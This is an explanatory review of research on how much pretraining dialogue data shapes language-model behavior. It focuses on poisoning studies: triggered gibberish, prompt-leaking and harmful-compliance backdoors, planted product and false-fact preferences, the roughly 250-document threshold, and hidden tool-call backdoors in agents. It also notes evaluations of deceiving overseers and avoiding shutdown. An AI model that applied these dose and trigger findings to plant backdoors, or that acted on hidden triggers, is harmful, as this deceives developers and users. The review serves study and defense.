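# How little dialogue data in pretraining is needed to shape a language model's later behavior

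## Training stages, dialogue data and how a dose is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens of web pages, papers and code, and learns only how text tends to continue. Much shorter stages then turn it into an assistant that answers questions and declines some requests. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) point out in *Alignment Pretraining* that research on making models behave well has mostly concentrated on those later stages, on the assumption that pretraining provides a fairly neutral starting point.

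That assumption now looks doubtful. Security researchers plant text in pretraining data to give a model behavior its developer does not want, a practice called poisoning, and some of that behavior persists in the finished assistant. Safety researchers have begun adding dialogues, refusals or stories about well-behaved AI to pretraining data to encourage good behavior. Both groups need to know how much pretraining text must show a behavior for the model to keep it through all later training. The amounts tried so far vary widely. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) went as low as one planted token in a million. Tice and colleagues used about one in a hundred, all from synthetic documents, which other models wrote for use as training data.

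### The training stages

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a recent pipeline in unusual detail, since the Allen Institute for AI releases the data and the intermediate models along with the finished ones. The smaller model has 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It went through 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining on selected, higher-quality text, then 50 billion more that included long documents, to extend how much text the model can take in at once. The result is the base model, which continues text well but does not reliably act as an assistant.

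Midtraining is the least precisely defined of these terms. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that it has no standard definition and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, often with code, mathematics and instruction-formatted text in the mix. According to the token counts in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), midtraining (including the long-document phase) came to 150 billion tokens for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, about 2.5 percent of its base-model training, and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3, another open model, about 29 percent. "1 percent of midtraining" could therefore mean 1.5 billion tokens or 32 billion.

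Post-training is small by comparison, 45 billion tokens for Olmo 3 and 37.5 billion for SmolLM3, which is under 1 percent of all training in both. It usually has three parts, and they differ in what they reward. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) sets out the objectives for OLMo 2, the previous generation of the same family:

- Midtraining, like pretraining, uses the next-token loss. For every token in the text the model incurs a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to that token.
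- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses the same penalty on example conversations, but counts only the assistant's tokens.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to one prompt and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write its own answers and reinforces those that score well, here with a program that checks them, plus a small penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

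A refusal dialogue in pretraining trains the model to write both the harmful request and the refusal, while the same dialogue in SFT trains it to write only the refusal.

All of these stages adjust the same parameters, so later stages can alter anything learned earlier. In practice, each stage most strongly affects the behavior its data covers. SFT competes most directly with dialogues from pretraining because it teaches answers in the format users will see. DPO can change tone or willingness to answer without adding new tasks. Reinforcement learning with a checker changes the behavior the checker scores, and can change other habits as a side effect. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 assistant, for example, Ettinger and colleagues report scores on AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, of 42.2 after SFT, 69.7 after DPO and 59.8 after the last stage, which reversed about a third of the gain from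 DPO. The safety score changed less, from 92.1 to 88.9 and then 89.5.

Those figures concern post-training stages overwriting each other. There is less evidence about behavior that comes from pretraining. Zhang and colleagues and Tice and colleagues both applied SFT and DPO, but neither group went on to reinforcement learning, which most current assistants go through.

### What dialogue looks like as training text

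To a model in pretraining, everything is a string of tokens. Three made-up snippets show how little separates the kinds of text at issue:

- An ordinary web page: "The ferry leaves at 14:10, except on Sundays between October and March."
- An instruction-answer pair: "Name two metals that tarnish." (blank line) "Silver and copper."
- A refusal dialogue: "How do I get into my neighbor's flat while she is away?" (blank line) "I can't help with entering someone's home without permission."

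Ettinger and colleagues on the Olmo team use a blank line to separate messages in the instruction data they put into midtraining. Finished assistants use special tokens to mark whose turn it is, and the team tested whether to introduce those tokens early. The base model began to emit them in its answers, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 percent to zero. With the same template written in ordinary characters, accuracy was 46.02 percent. Most of the drop occurred because the scoring program failed to find the answer among the special tokens, so the model's mathematical ability probably survived, but the team still left the tokens for SFT.

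The dialogue data in a base model's training and in SFT often has the same content, only formatted differently, and this matters when comparing doses across the two.

### Documents, tokens and shares

A dose is the amount of a given kind of data in training. Researchers state it as a number of documents, a number of tokens, or a share of all tokens, and the conversions are simple arithmetic:

tokens = documents × average length

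share = tokens ÷ corpus size

Suppose a developer mixes 100 million tokens of refusal dialogues into a corpus of 100 billion tokens. The dialogues make up 0.1 percent of the corpus. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the same dialogues would make up 0.001 percent.

Converting a token count into a document count requires the average document length, which varies between datasets. The Olmo 3 midtraining mix contains two instruction sets. One, from the earlier Tülu 3 project, has 1.45 million documents and 1.1 billion tokens, or about 760 tokens per document. The other, Flan, has 14.8 million documents and 5 billion tokens, or about 340 per document. 100 million tokens is therefore about 130,000 dialogues at 760 tokens each, but nearly 300,000 at 340. The poisoning literature includes findings of both "250 documents" and "0.1 percent", and comparing them requires the document length and the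 corpus size.

A share also depends on the choice of denominator. Those two instruction sets make up 6.1 percent of Olmo 3's midtraining mix, but about 0.1 percent of pretraining and midtraining combined, not counting dialogues already in the web pages. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only one could badly misjudge how much instruction data the developers used.

Repetition also makes token counts ambiguous. A dose in tokens can mean the amount of distinct text or the amount of text processed, and these differ whenever a developer repeats a small set to reach a target share. Tice and colleagues, for instance, trained on their SFT data twice, for about 4 billion tokens in total.

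### Twenty tokens per parameter

The number of tokens in a given percentage depends on corpus size, which researchers usually set from model size using a rule of thumb. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training text. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND operations, so at a given budget a bigger model must train on less text. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and looked for the combination of N and D with the lowest loss at each budget. The best N and the best D both grew roughly as the square root of C, so their ratio stayed roughly constant at about 20 tokens per parameter, or 20.2 billion tokens for a 1-billion-parameter model and 205.1 billion for a 10-billion-parameter model.

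As a test, the researchers trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as the earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, while Gopher scored 60.0 percent.

The rule gives the best model for a given training budget. It doesn't limit how much data is useful, and developers now routinely train on more than it recommends because a small model trained for longer is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining, and *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts recent production systems at hundreds to thousands of tokens per parameter. For Olmo 3, the ratio works out to about 850 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 170 for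 the 32-billion one.

| Training corpus | Size in tokens | Share that 100 million tokens makes up | Tokens in a 0.1 percent dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-billion-parameter model at the rule of thumb | 20 billion | 0.5% | 20 million |
| Poisoning runs of Zhang and colleagues | 100 billion | 0.1% | 100 million |
| Chinchilla | 1.4 trillion | 0.007% | 1.4 billion |
| Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters), pretraining only | 5.93 trillion | 0.0017% | 5.9 billion |
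| A 10-trillion-token run | 10 trillion | 0.001% | 10 billion |

In an experiment that follows the rule, a model ten times larger trains on ten times more text, so a fixed percentage means ten times more planted tokens. If both models pick up the behavior equally well, the percentage may be what counts, or both token counts may already have been more than sufficient, and the result would not show which. Zhang and colleagues describe themselves as roughly following the rule, but they gave all their models the same 100 billion tokens, about 14 per parameter for the largest and 165 for the smallest. Each of their percentages therefore corresponds to the same token count at every model size. For a 7-billion-parameter model, their 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens, while 0.1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining at the same size is nearly sixty times that.

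### Three things "enough" can mean

A dose-response curve shows how a measured behavior changes as the dose rises and everything else stays fixed. "Enough data" could mean any of several points on the curve.

One way to define "how little" is the smallest dose with any measurable effect. That dose depends on the test as much as on the model. If an untreated model shows the behavior on 2 of 100 test prompts and a treated one on 4, nobody can tell whether the data had an effect. With 10,000 prompts, the same rates would show a clear difference between those two models. Even then, the difference might come from chance variation between training runs. Ruling that out requires repeating the pretraining runs with different random seeds, which is expensive, and Tice and colleagues could not afford to do it.

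Another threshold is the dose beyond which more data adds little. Developers paying for synthetic dialogues probably care about this one most, and it can be well above the smallest dose with a detectable effect. When Zhang and colleagues varied the dose of one planted behavior, the effect was clear from 0.001 percent, and 0.01 percent had about as much effect as 0.1 percent.

Another measure is the dose whose effect remains after post-training. Zhang and colleagues call a planted behavior persistent if it has a measurable effect after SFT and DPO, compared with models that never had the planted text. Both of their thresholds above are for persistence in this sense. Base models do not converse properly, so they found most of their behaviors hard to score in those models and gave only sample outputs for that stage. A dose too small to persist may still have changed the base model, which their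 percentages don't measure.

Persistence in this sense is a difference between models trained with and without the pretraining data, so a model can show the behavior even when the data has no persistent effect. Suppose post-training alone gets a model to refuse 97 percent of harmful requests, and a model also trained on refusal data during pretraining refuses the same share. The pretraining data has no persistent effect on that test, though it might on another, for example after someone fine-tunes the model to be less cautious. A persistent effect can also be real but too small to justify adding the data.

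Persistence is also always measured through a particular post-training. Tice and colleagues used 2.15 million conversations for SFT, 150,000 of them about safety, and 270,000 pairs for DPO. Olmo 3's post-training used roughly ten times as many tokens as their SFT, so a dose whose effect lasts through their post-training may not last through Olmo 3's.

### Backdoors and dispositions

A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when a particular trigger, usually an odd string of characters, is in the prompt. Researchers measure it by the attack success rate, which is the share of test prompts with the trigger that produce the behavior, and compare this with the rate on prompts without the trigger. In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the planted behavior was answering with gibberish. An answer counted as gibberish if its perplexity under a second language model was above 100, which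 means roughly that the second model gave the average token in the answer a probability below 1 percent. A model without the backdoor almost never answers this way, so even a weak effect is easy to detect.

A disposition is a tendency, such as refusing harmful requests, that shows across many kinds of prompts without a trigger. Because there is no trigger to test, researchers have to sample widely and compare the treated model with an untreated one. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned (such as deceiving an overseer or avoiding shutdown), and recorded how often the model picked the misaligned action, averaged over eight variants of the prompt. They generated training documents about situations similar to those in 2,671 of the scenarios, and none for the other 1,503. The second group is more informative, because a model could do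 well on the first by learning what AI systems do in those specific situations. One weakness of the test, which the team acknowledges, is that choosing between two written options is very different from acting over many steps with real tools.

Some behaviors fall in between, because they need no trigger but appear only on certain topics. Zhang and colleagues also trained models to favor one product over a rival, or a false claim over a true one, for any user who asked. This preference covers only the comparisons in the planted dialogues, so a model that learns to recommend one brand of printer has not learned to promote products in general.

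A test of refusal has to include harmless requests as well as harmful ones, because a model that declines everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. The harmless requests should preferably sound alarming, and the test has to count how many the model declines, a failure researchers call over-refusal. While a backdoor only has to tie one string to one kind of response, a disposition to refuse has to extend to harmful requests unlike any in the training dialogues, but not to harmless requests that closely resemble those dialogues.

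## What 0.1 percent of planted dialogues did

Zhang and colleagues planted four behaviors in pretraining data, each at a dose of 0.1 percent, and three were still measurable after post-training. They released the study in October 2024 and published a revised version in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. Most earlier poisoning experiments had tampered with post-training data. Text planted there has more effect, but outsiders are less likely to get any in because developers often check that data by hand. The team says it was the first to plant text in pretraining data and follow its effects through to a finished chatbot.

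The team chose 0.1 percent because it seemed like an amount an attacker could plant. They estimated that an outsider could control up to 0.27 percent of the pretraining corpus of OLMo, the open model family that later produced Olmo 3. They did not base the figure on how much text any of the four behaviors requires, and they never tried a smaller amount for three of the four.

### The experiment

The models had 604 million, 1 billion, 2 billion, 4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The team pretrained each one from scratch with OLMo's code, on 100 billion tokens sampled from OLMo's corpus, so 0.1 percent is 100 million tokens. They planted user-assistant dialogues at random positions in the corpus, and each model received dialogues for only one kind of behavior. They compared these models with models of the same sizes trained without planted dialogues.

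For SFT, the team used two public datasets. They trained the models to be helpful on OpenAssistant, a collection of assistant conversations, and to be safe on the preferred answers from HH-RLHF, a set of answer pairs labeled with human preferences. Some of those preferred answers are unsafe, so the team used Llama Guard 2, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to remove the unsafe ones. DPO used the same two datasets.

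The planted dialogues imitated the chat formats of five existing models, written out as ordinary text. Post-training used a sixth format, OLMo's own, which marks the turns with special tokens. A planted behavior could reach the finished assistant only if the model carried it over from one format to another. This makes the positive results more impressive and more relevant to ordinary developers, whose pretraining dialogues come in many formats and rarely match the final one. Dialogue may not be the most durable way to present a behavior, since Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that written statements persisted better in most of their configurations.

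Zhang and colleagues planned to release 105 models, covering 7 poisoning conditions, 5 sizes and 3 stages of training. The 7 conditions correspond to four doses of the gibberish behavior and one dose of each of the other three behaviors. The total doesn't include repeated runs with different random seeds, so each result apparently comes from a single pretraining run per size. The lack of repeated runs hardly matters for the gibberish behavior, because the effect was so large, but it matters more for the preferences.

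### Four behaviors after post-training

When the trigger was present, poisoned models answered up to 100 percent of prompts with gibberish, even after both SFT and DPO. Without the trigger, they produced gibberish no more often than unpoisoned models, and the team found no significant differences on standard benchmarks. A developer running the usual tests would therefore probably not notice the poisoning.

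**Repeating the prompt on a trigger.** The trigger was supposed to make the model repeat whatever text came before it, which could expose private instructions. The team measured how much of the prompt reappeared in the same order in the answer, taking the best of up to ten sampled answers. They compared this with untreated models given a hand-written request to reveal the prompt. This comparison is stricter than necessary to show persistence, since an untreated model has no reason to respond to the trigger. In the 604-million-parameter model, the trigger recovered less text than the hand-written request. In the larger models it recovered more, and its advantage grew as the team sampled more answers.

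This was the only behavior that clearly strengthened with model size, even though the larger models had less training text per parameter. In the revised paper, the team suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better.

One attack aimed to make the model prefer a particular product or claim without a trigger. The team chose 50 pairs of competing products and 50 pairs of items with a factual difference, such as which of two continents is larger. For each pair, the planted dialogues always favored the same side, and for facts that side was false. The team then gave the model new questions about the same pairs, each with two written answers, and checked which answer the model gave the higher probability. For both products and facts, poisoned models consistently leaned further toward the planted side than unpoisoned models did.

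This effect was much smaller than for gibberish. The plotted increases over untreated models were all about 25 percentage points or less, so on most questions the planted dialogues did not change which answer the model favored. The word "persisted" covers both this partial shift and a backdoor that worked almost every time.

**Complying with harmful requests on a trigger.** The team tested this behavior on JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, and used Llama Guard 2 to judge the answers. Poisoned models gave no more unsafe answers than unpoisoned ones. The planted dialogues still affected the finished models, whose answers frequently broke down into incoherent text when the prompt contained the trigger.

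### Only gibberish had a dose ladder

To find out how little planted text would work, Zhang and colleagues took the gibberish behavior, which they considered their most potent, and cut the amount of planted text tenfold at each step. They say they tested only this behavior because every step required new pretraining runs at all five model sizes.

| Dose | Planted tokens | Gibberish, after SFT and DPO | The other three behaviors |
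|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 million | Up to 100% of prompts | Two persisted, harmful compliance did not |
| 0.01% | 10 million | Similar to 0.1% | Not tested |
| 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect | Not tested |
| 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect reported | Not tested |

For gibberish, 0.1 percent was at least ten times the dose needed for the full effect and about a hundred times the dose needed for a clear effect. The tested doses were far apart, so the smallest dose with a clear effect could be anywhere between 100,000 and 1 million tokens.

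Gibberish probably needs less text than most behaviors because the trigger never varies and the output doesn't have to make sense or relate to the question. The model only has to learn to stop writing normal text when one particular string appears. To repeat a prompt, it has to copy text it has never encountered, and to express a preference, it has to learn which side to favor in each pair. The team chose gibberish for the ladder because it already had the strongest effect, so its threshold is probably the lowest of the four.

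Under the study's conditions, 0.1 percent was enough for repeating the prompt and for the preferences. The minimum for these could be 0.1 percent or a hundredth of that. The study does not establish a sufficient dose for harmful compliance. It supports the claim that 0.001 percent of pretraining data can shape a model's behavior only for one backdoor, the easiest of the three to learn.

*Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) provides some independent support for two of the backdoors. It combined ten unrelated experiments in one pretraining run, including one that repeated the gibberish and prompt-copying backdoors. The main model had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 210 billion tokens, of which the two backdoors together made up 235 million, or about 0.11 percent. With the trigger in the prompt, the model leaked a significantly larger fraction of its prompts. Since the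 model trained on about 140 tokens per parameter, installing a backdoor with this little data does not seem to require an undertrained model.

### Why harmful compliance failed

In the October 2024 version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues attributed this result to ordinary safety fine-tuning overwriting the backdoor. In the ICLR version, they wrote instead that SFT and DPO were not responsible, because at a dose of 0.1 percent the models could not reliably produce the behavior "even before any safety training".

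The result is about persistence only if the models had learned to comply and post-training then removed the behavior. That would mean post-training can erase a behavior that 100 million tokens of pretraining taught. If the models never learned to comply properly, post-training had little to erase, and the result is about how hard the behavior is to teach.

The original explanation is appealing because, of the four behaviors, this is the only one that post-training specifically targeted. The safety data for SFT consisted of acceptable answers to the same kind of request, and DPO then rewarded preferred answers over worse ones. The description of the post-training data doesn't suggest that it taught the models which printer brand is better or included gibberish for DPO to penalize.

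However, the post-training data didn't contain the trigger, so a model can learn to answer safely in general and still behave differently when the trigger appears. The gibberish result is an example of this. Every normal answer in the SFT data was, in a sense, an example against gibberish, yet the trigger still produced gibberish almost every time. Zhang and colleagues also point to Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which found that safety training mostly failed to remove backdoors, though in that experiment the researchers had installed them by fine-tuning a model that was already trained.

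The incoherent answers are further evidence that SFT and DPO did not simply erase the connection between the trigger and the planted dialogues. If they had, the trigger should have had no effect on the finished model, but the model apparently still responded to it with text that made little sense.

The models were weak. Across eight benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51 percent, while the fully trained OLMo model of the same size averaged 63 percent and even the fully trained 1-billion-parameter model averaged 56 percent. Answering a harmful request requires a coherent, relevant reply to an open-ended question, and models this weak may not have been able to produce one reliably after so few examples.

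There is little direct evidence for this explanation. The team did not report how often the base models complied. They printed one sample, in which a 7-billion-parameter base model starts to answer a harmful request and then drifts into nonsense. In another sample, a base model of the same size writes several fluent sentences recommending one printer brand over another, so these models could sometimes converse coherently on an easier subject.

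A poor result in the base model also doesn't prove that the model learned nothing. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the planted behavior was rare after pretraining and emerged only when SFT taught the model the chat format. The model here could also have learned the behavior, with safety data suppressing it just when it would otherwise have appeared.

Llama Guard 2 judges whether an answer is unsafe, so it will probably rate a string of disconnected phrases as safe, even if they came from a failed attempt to comply. Measuring coherence separately would have shown how many of the "safe" answers were failures of this kind and how many were refusals.

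The revised explanation fits the evidence better than the original one, mainly because the trigger still had an effect after post-training. But weak models and opposing safety data could both have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A useful test would be to post-train the same base models on the helpfulness conversations without the safety data. If the trigger then produced coherent harmful answers, the safety data must have been suppressing them. If the answers were still incoherent, the models had probably never learned the behavior.

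Until someone runs a test like that, this result is poor evidence that post-training erases what a model learned in pretraining, or that including 0.1 percent of such text is harmless. Zhang and colleagues say that a more capable model with enough planted data might well learn the behavior.

### A million tokens per preference

The preferences are the closest thing in this study to a disposition. They also show that a total dose can be misleading when it covers many things.

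There were 100 preferences, 50 for products and 50 for facts. The paper does not state whether the two groups shared one set of models. The count of seven poisoning conditions implies that they did, since separate runs for products and facts would have made eight. On that assumption, the 100 million planted tokens come to an average of 1 million tokens per preference:

100 million tokens ÷ 100 preferences = 1 million tokens per preference

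This is 0.001 percent of the corpus, which is also the lowest dose at which gibberish clearly persisted. If products and facts had separate budgets after all, the figure would be 2 million tokens.

Those million tokens contained very little distinct text. According to the appendix, Zhang and colleagues generated 50 questions for each pair, planted 40 of them and kept 10 for testing. That makes 4,000 planted dialogues, each accounting for 25,000 tokens. A short question with a one-sentence answer might take about 50 tokens, including the chat format, so each dialogue would have to appear about 500 times to fill the budget. Each preference would then have roughly 2,000 tokens of distinct text.

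The 50-token length is an estimate, but any realistic length implies heavy repetition. So the result doesn't show whether the models needed a million tokens per preference or would have done as well with far fewer repetitions. It is also weak evidence about what a million tokens of varied text would do. Variety might help the model apply a preference more widely, or it might weaken the effect because no single statement appears often enough.

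The 10 test questions per pair were new, so the models could extend a preference beyond the planted questions to others about the same two products. The test did not cover broader cases, such as questions that introduced a third brand or asked for a recommendation without naming the two rivals.

The scoring method also limits the conclusion. The team counted which of two prepared answers the model gave a higher probability. When an untreated model gives two brands almost equal probability, a slight shift is enough to change the result, and a user who asks the question in a chat might not notice a difference. Each category had 500 test questions, but they came in groups of ten about the same pair, so the results depend more on the 50 pairs than on 500 independent questions. The best evidence that the shift wasn't due to chance is that it went the same way for products and for facts, across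 models that the team had trained separately.

Post-training probably did little to counter these preferences, because general conversations and safety data rarely include comparisons of two particular brands, and the team did nothing to correct the planted answers. The result shows that a preference can survive training on other subjects. It is unknown whether it would survive even a small amount of post-training data on the same comparisons.

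The preference dialogues and the harmful-compliance dialogues had the same total number of tokens, but the compliance dialogues all taught one behavior. That behavior therefore got about a hundred times as many tokens as any single preference, yet it still did not appear. The hundred preferences could have helped each other somewhat, for example by teaching the model to pick a side firmly whenever a user compares two things. But the model still had to learn which side to pick from each preference's own share of the text. In this study, the kind of behavior evidently mattered more than the number of tokens. Working out what this implies for safety data requires evidence from outside poisoning research.

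### Short pretraining and light post-training

The 100 billion tokens were about 5 percent of OLMo's full pretraining run. Zhang and colleagues shortened the learning-rate schedule to match, so the updates shrank over the shorter run as they normally would over the full one. The models therefore come from complete small-scale runs rather than full-scale runs stopped early.

A full run would be about 20 times longer, at roughly 2 trillion tokens. To scale up the lowest effective dose for the gibberish backdoor, a developer could either keep the share at 0.001 percent, which would mean planting 20 million tokens, or keep the count at 1 million tokens, which would reduce the share to 0.00005 percent. The experiment can't show which of these would preserve the effect, because every model trained on the same amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*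 (2025) supports keeping the number of planted examples constant.

The direction of the error is hard to guess. Longer training makes a model more capable, which might help it learn a complicated behavior such as harmful compliance. It also puts much more ordinary text between the planted examples, which might weaken their effect. The team observed that longer training makes models better and poisoning more noticeable, and called for experiments on how training length changes the effect.

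Post-training was light by current standards. It included no reinforcement learning, and SFT and DPO used the same two public datasets, so DPO introduced a new objective but no new subject matter. The gibberish backdoor seems the most likely to survive heavier post-training, because normal post-training data would rarely include its trigger. The preferences seem more vulnerable because they were weaker, and any user question about one of the pairs in the post-training data could counteract them directly.

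To settle some of this, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers plant harmless backdoors at several doses in their own large pretraining runs and measure what remains at the end of the pipeline. That would extend the comparison of doses to models of realistic size and training length. To learn about anything beyond backdoors, developers would also have to plant harmless behaviors that need no trigger, at more than one dose.

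## Deciding whether to count examples or percentages

A developer who finds how much dialogue data works in a small pretraining run has to work out how much a large run needs. Suppose a 1-billion-parameter model trains on 20 billion tokens, and 20 million tokens of refusal dialogues have the desired effect. That is 0.1 percent of the corpus, or 40,000 dialogues at 500 tokens each. If models need a fixed percentage of such text, a run of 10 trillion tokens requires 10 billion tokens of refusals, or 20 million dialogues. If they need a fixed number of examples, the original 40,000 dialogues are still enough, although they make up 0.0002 percent of the larger corpus.

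The two answers differ by a factor of 500. A developer who wrongly assumes a fixed share pays for millions of unnecessary dialogues. A developer who makes the opposite mistake may finish a very expensive training run before discovering that the data had no effect. Larger corpora would be safer from poisoning if an attacker needed a fixed share, because the attacker would have to place more text in them, but easier to poison if a fixed number were enough, because they offer more places to hide the same few documents.

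### 250 documents at every size

The main evidence for a fixed number of examples is *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which Souly, Rando and colleagues released in October 2025. They pretrained 72 models with the gibberish backdoor that Zhang and colleagues had introduced. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each corpus, and trained every combination with three random seeds.

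Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, the team had it continue 300 passages with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035 percent of the corpus for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor worked in both, even though the poisoned share was about 22 times smaller for the larger model. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor after a similar number of poisoned documents, most consistently in the runs with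 500.

Comparing models of different sizes does not cleanly separate the effect of the number of examples from the effect of their percentage of the training data, because the larger models had more parameters as well as more text. Larger models tend to learn more from each example, which could offset the examples' smaller share of the text. Souly and colleagues acknowledge that this may partly explain their results.

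The runs on half and double the usual amount of text are a better test because the corpus size varies fourfold while the model size stays the same. If the backdoor needed a fixed share of the corpus, the larger corpus would require four times as many documents. Since 100 documents were too few in the smaller corpus, the larger one would have needed more than 400, but 250 were enough. This rules out a fixed-share rule for this backdoor, at least in models of up to 2 billion parameters, but not a weaker dependence on corpus size. With only three doses tested, a threshold that doubled from 110 documents to 220 would have produced the same results.

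### Spacing and forgetting

Gibberish is an unusually easy behavior to teach, so the team also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They started with a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved halfway through its pretraining, and trained it for 300 more steps. In each step, the model processes 1,024 pieces of text and then adjusts its parameters once. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent across runs, or about 300 to 15,000 examples per run. The backdoor worked about equally often in runs that had processed the same number of poisoned examples, even though the runs with lower shares had processed much more clean text by then.

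The way poisoned examples were spread across batches also mattered. When the team packed more of them into each batch, the model needed more in total to learn the backdoor. The team hypothesizes that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments. A hundred poisoned examples in one batch contribute to a single adjustment, while a hundred spread over different batches contribute to a hundred, each building on the last. In a test with batches made up entirely of poisoned examples, the model needed about four batches, or 4,000 examples, to learn the backdoor. The team notes that an attacker's documents would rarely land in the same batch. This effect is more relevant to developers, who can choose whether to spread safety data through the whole run or put it in one block.

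The test with fully poisoned batches also showed that clean text before the poisoning made little difference. When the team kept the learning rate the same, Pythia picked up the backdoor at about the same rate a quarter of the way through pretraining, halfway through, and just before the end.

After the poisoning, the team continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 3.6 billion tokens, and the backdoor's success rate slowly fell. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took longer than the one before. The speed also depended on how the team had mixed in the poisoned examples, but they compared only three mixtures and found no clear pattern.

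This forgetting could keep the constant number from holding in much larger corpora. In the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus, 250 documents appear about once every billion tokens, so the model forgets little between one and the next. In a 10-trillion-token corpus, they would appear once every 40 billion tokens, a much longer gap than the stretches of clean training in these tests. The effects of successive documents might still add up, but the experiments don't establish that.

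### Constant for a given training recipe

The team found similar results in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The equation they fitted to the results was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

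where n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples. According to this equation, a dataset a hundred times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. The team cautions that other equations could fit the same results.

When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned to switch to German, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80 percent in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, mattered much more than dataset size. In the smallest dataset, cutting the learning rate to a sixteenth raised the required number from 20 to 90. A number that works in one training setup may therefore be too small in another, even for the same behavior and the same model.

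A more important limitation of the Llama experiment, for anyone planning safety data, is that each dataset had equal numbers of poisoned examples and refusals of harmful requests that lacked the trigger. Only the amount of harmless instruction data varied independently. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data does little to dilute the backdoor, but not what would happen with a hundred times as many refusals.

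Souly and colleagues did not test whether any of their pretraining backdoors survive realistic post-training. As a small substitute, they trained the language-switching models on 2,000 German questions with English answers, which reduced the backdoor's success rate in Pythia almost to zero. This was a harsh test because every example taught the model not to write German, while ordinary post-training rarely targets a planted behavior so directly. Still, the finding that 250 documents are enough applies to a base model, and a developer who wants an effect in the finished assistant can't assume that 250 will be enough.

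### Two sets of token thresholds

Zhang and colleagues did measure the gibberish backdoor after SFT and DPO, so their doses provide a rough check. Converted to tokens, the two sets of results are consistent:

| Experiment | Planted tokens | Gibberish backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 0.0001% | 100,000 | No clear effect |
| Souly and colleagues, 100 documents | 168,000 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, 250 documents | 420,000 | Succeeded |
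| Zhang and colleagues, 0.001% | 1 million | Clear effect |

Together, the two experiments would put the threshold between 168,000 and 420,000 tokens, but they differ in several ways. Zhang and colleagues planted short dialogues and counted how often the finished assistant answered with gibberish. Souly and colleagues planted longer web-style documents and measured the average rise in perplexity in the base model. If post-training weakens the backdoor, an amount of planted data that is just enough for the base model could be too little for the assistant.

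The agreement also depends on counting tokens. The dialogues in the earlier study consisted of little more than the trigger and a random string of 256 bytes. If each was 200 to 300 tokens long, the lowest dose contained 330 to 500 dialogues, more than the 250 documents that worked in the later study. Longer documents may each teach the model more, or post-training may have removed a weak backdoor. Either way, a developer can't apply the figure of 250 to documents of a different length.

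### Larger numbers for harder behaviors

*SilentCall* (2026) also reports that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share in fine-tuning, this time for a harder behavior. The experiment included 161 runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, with a backdoor that makes an AI agent issue a hidden call to an outside tool. The runs used 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90 percent success rate. Runs with 750 did not reach it reliably, even when those examples made up almost half of the dataset, and success became common only at about 1,000. This is good evidence against a fixed required share, although the benign data varied only fourfold. The required number was also more than ten times what GPT-3.5 Turbo needed to learn to switch languages.

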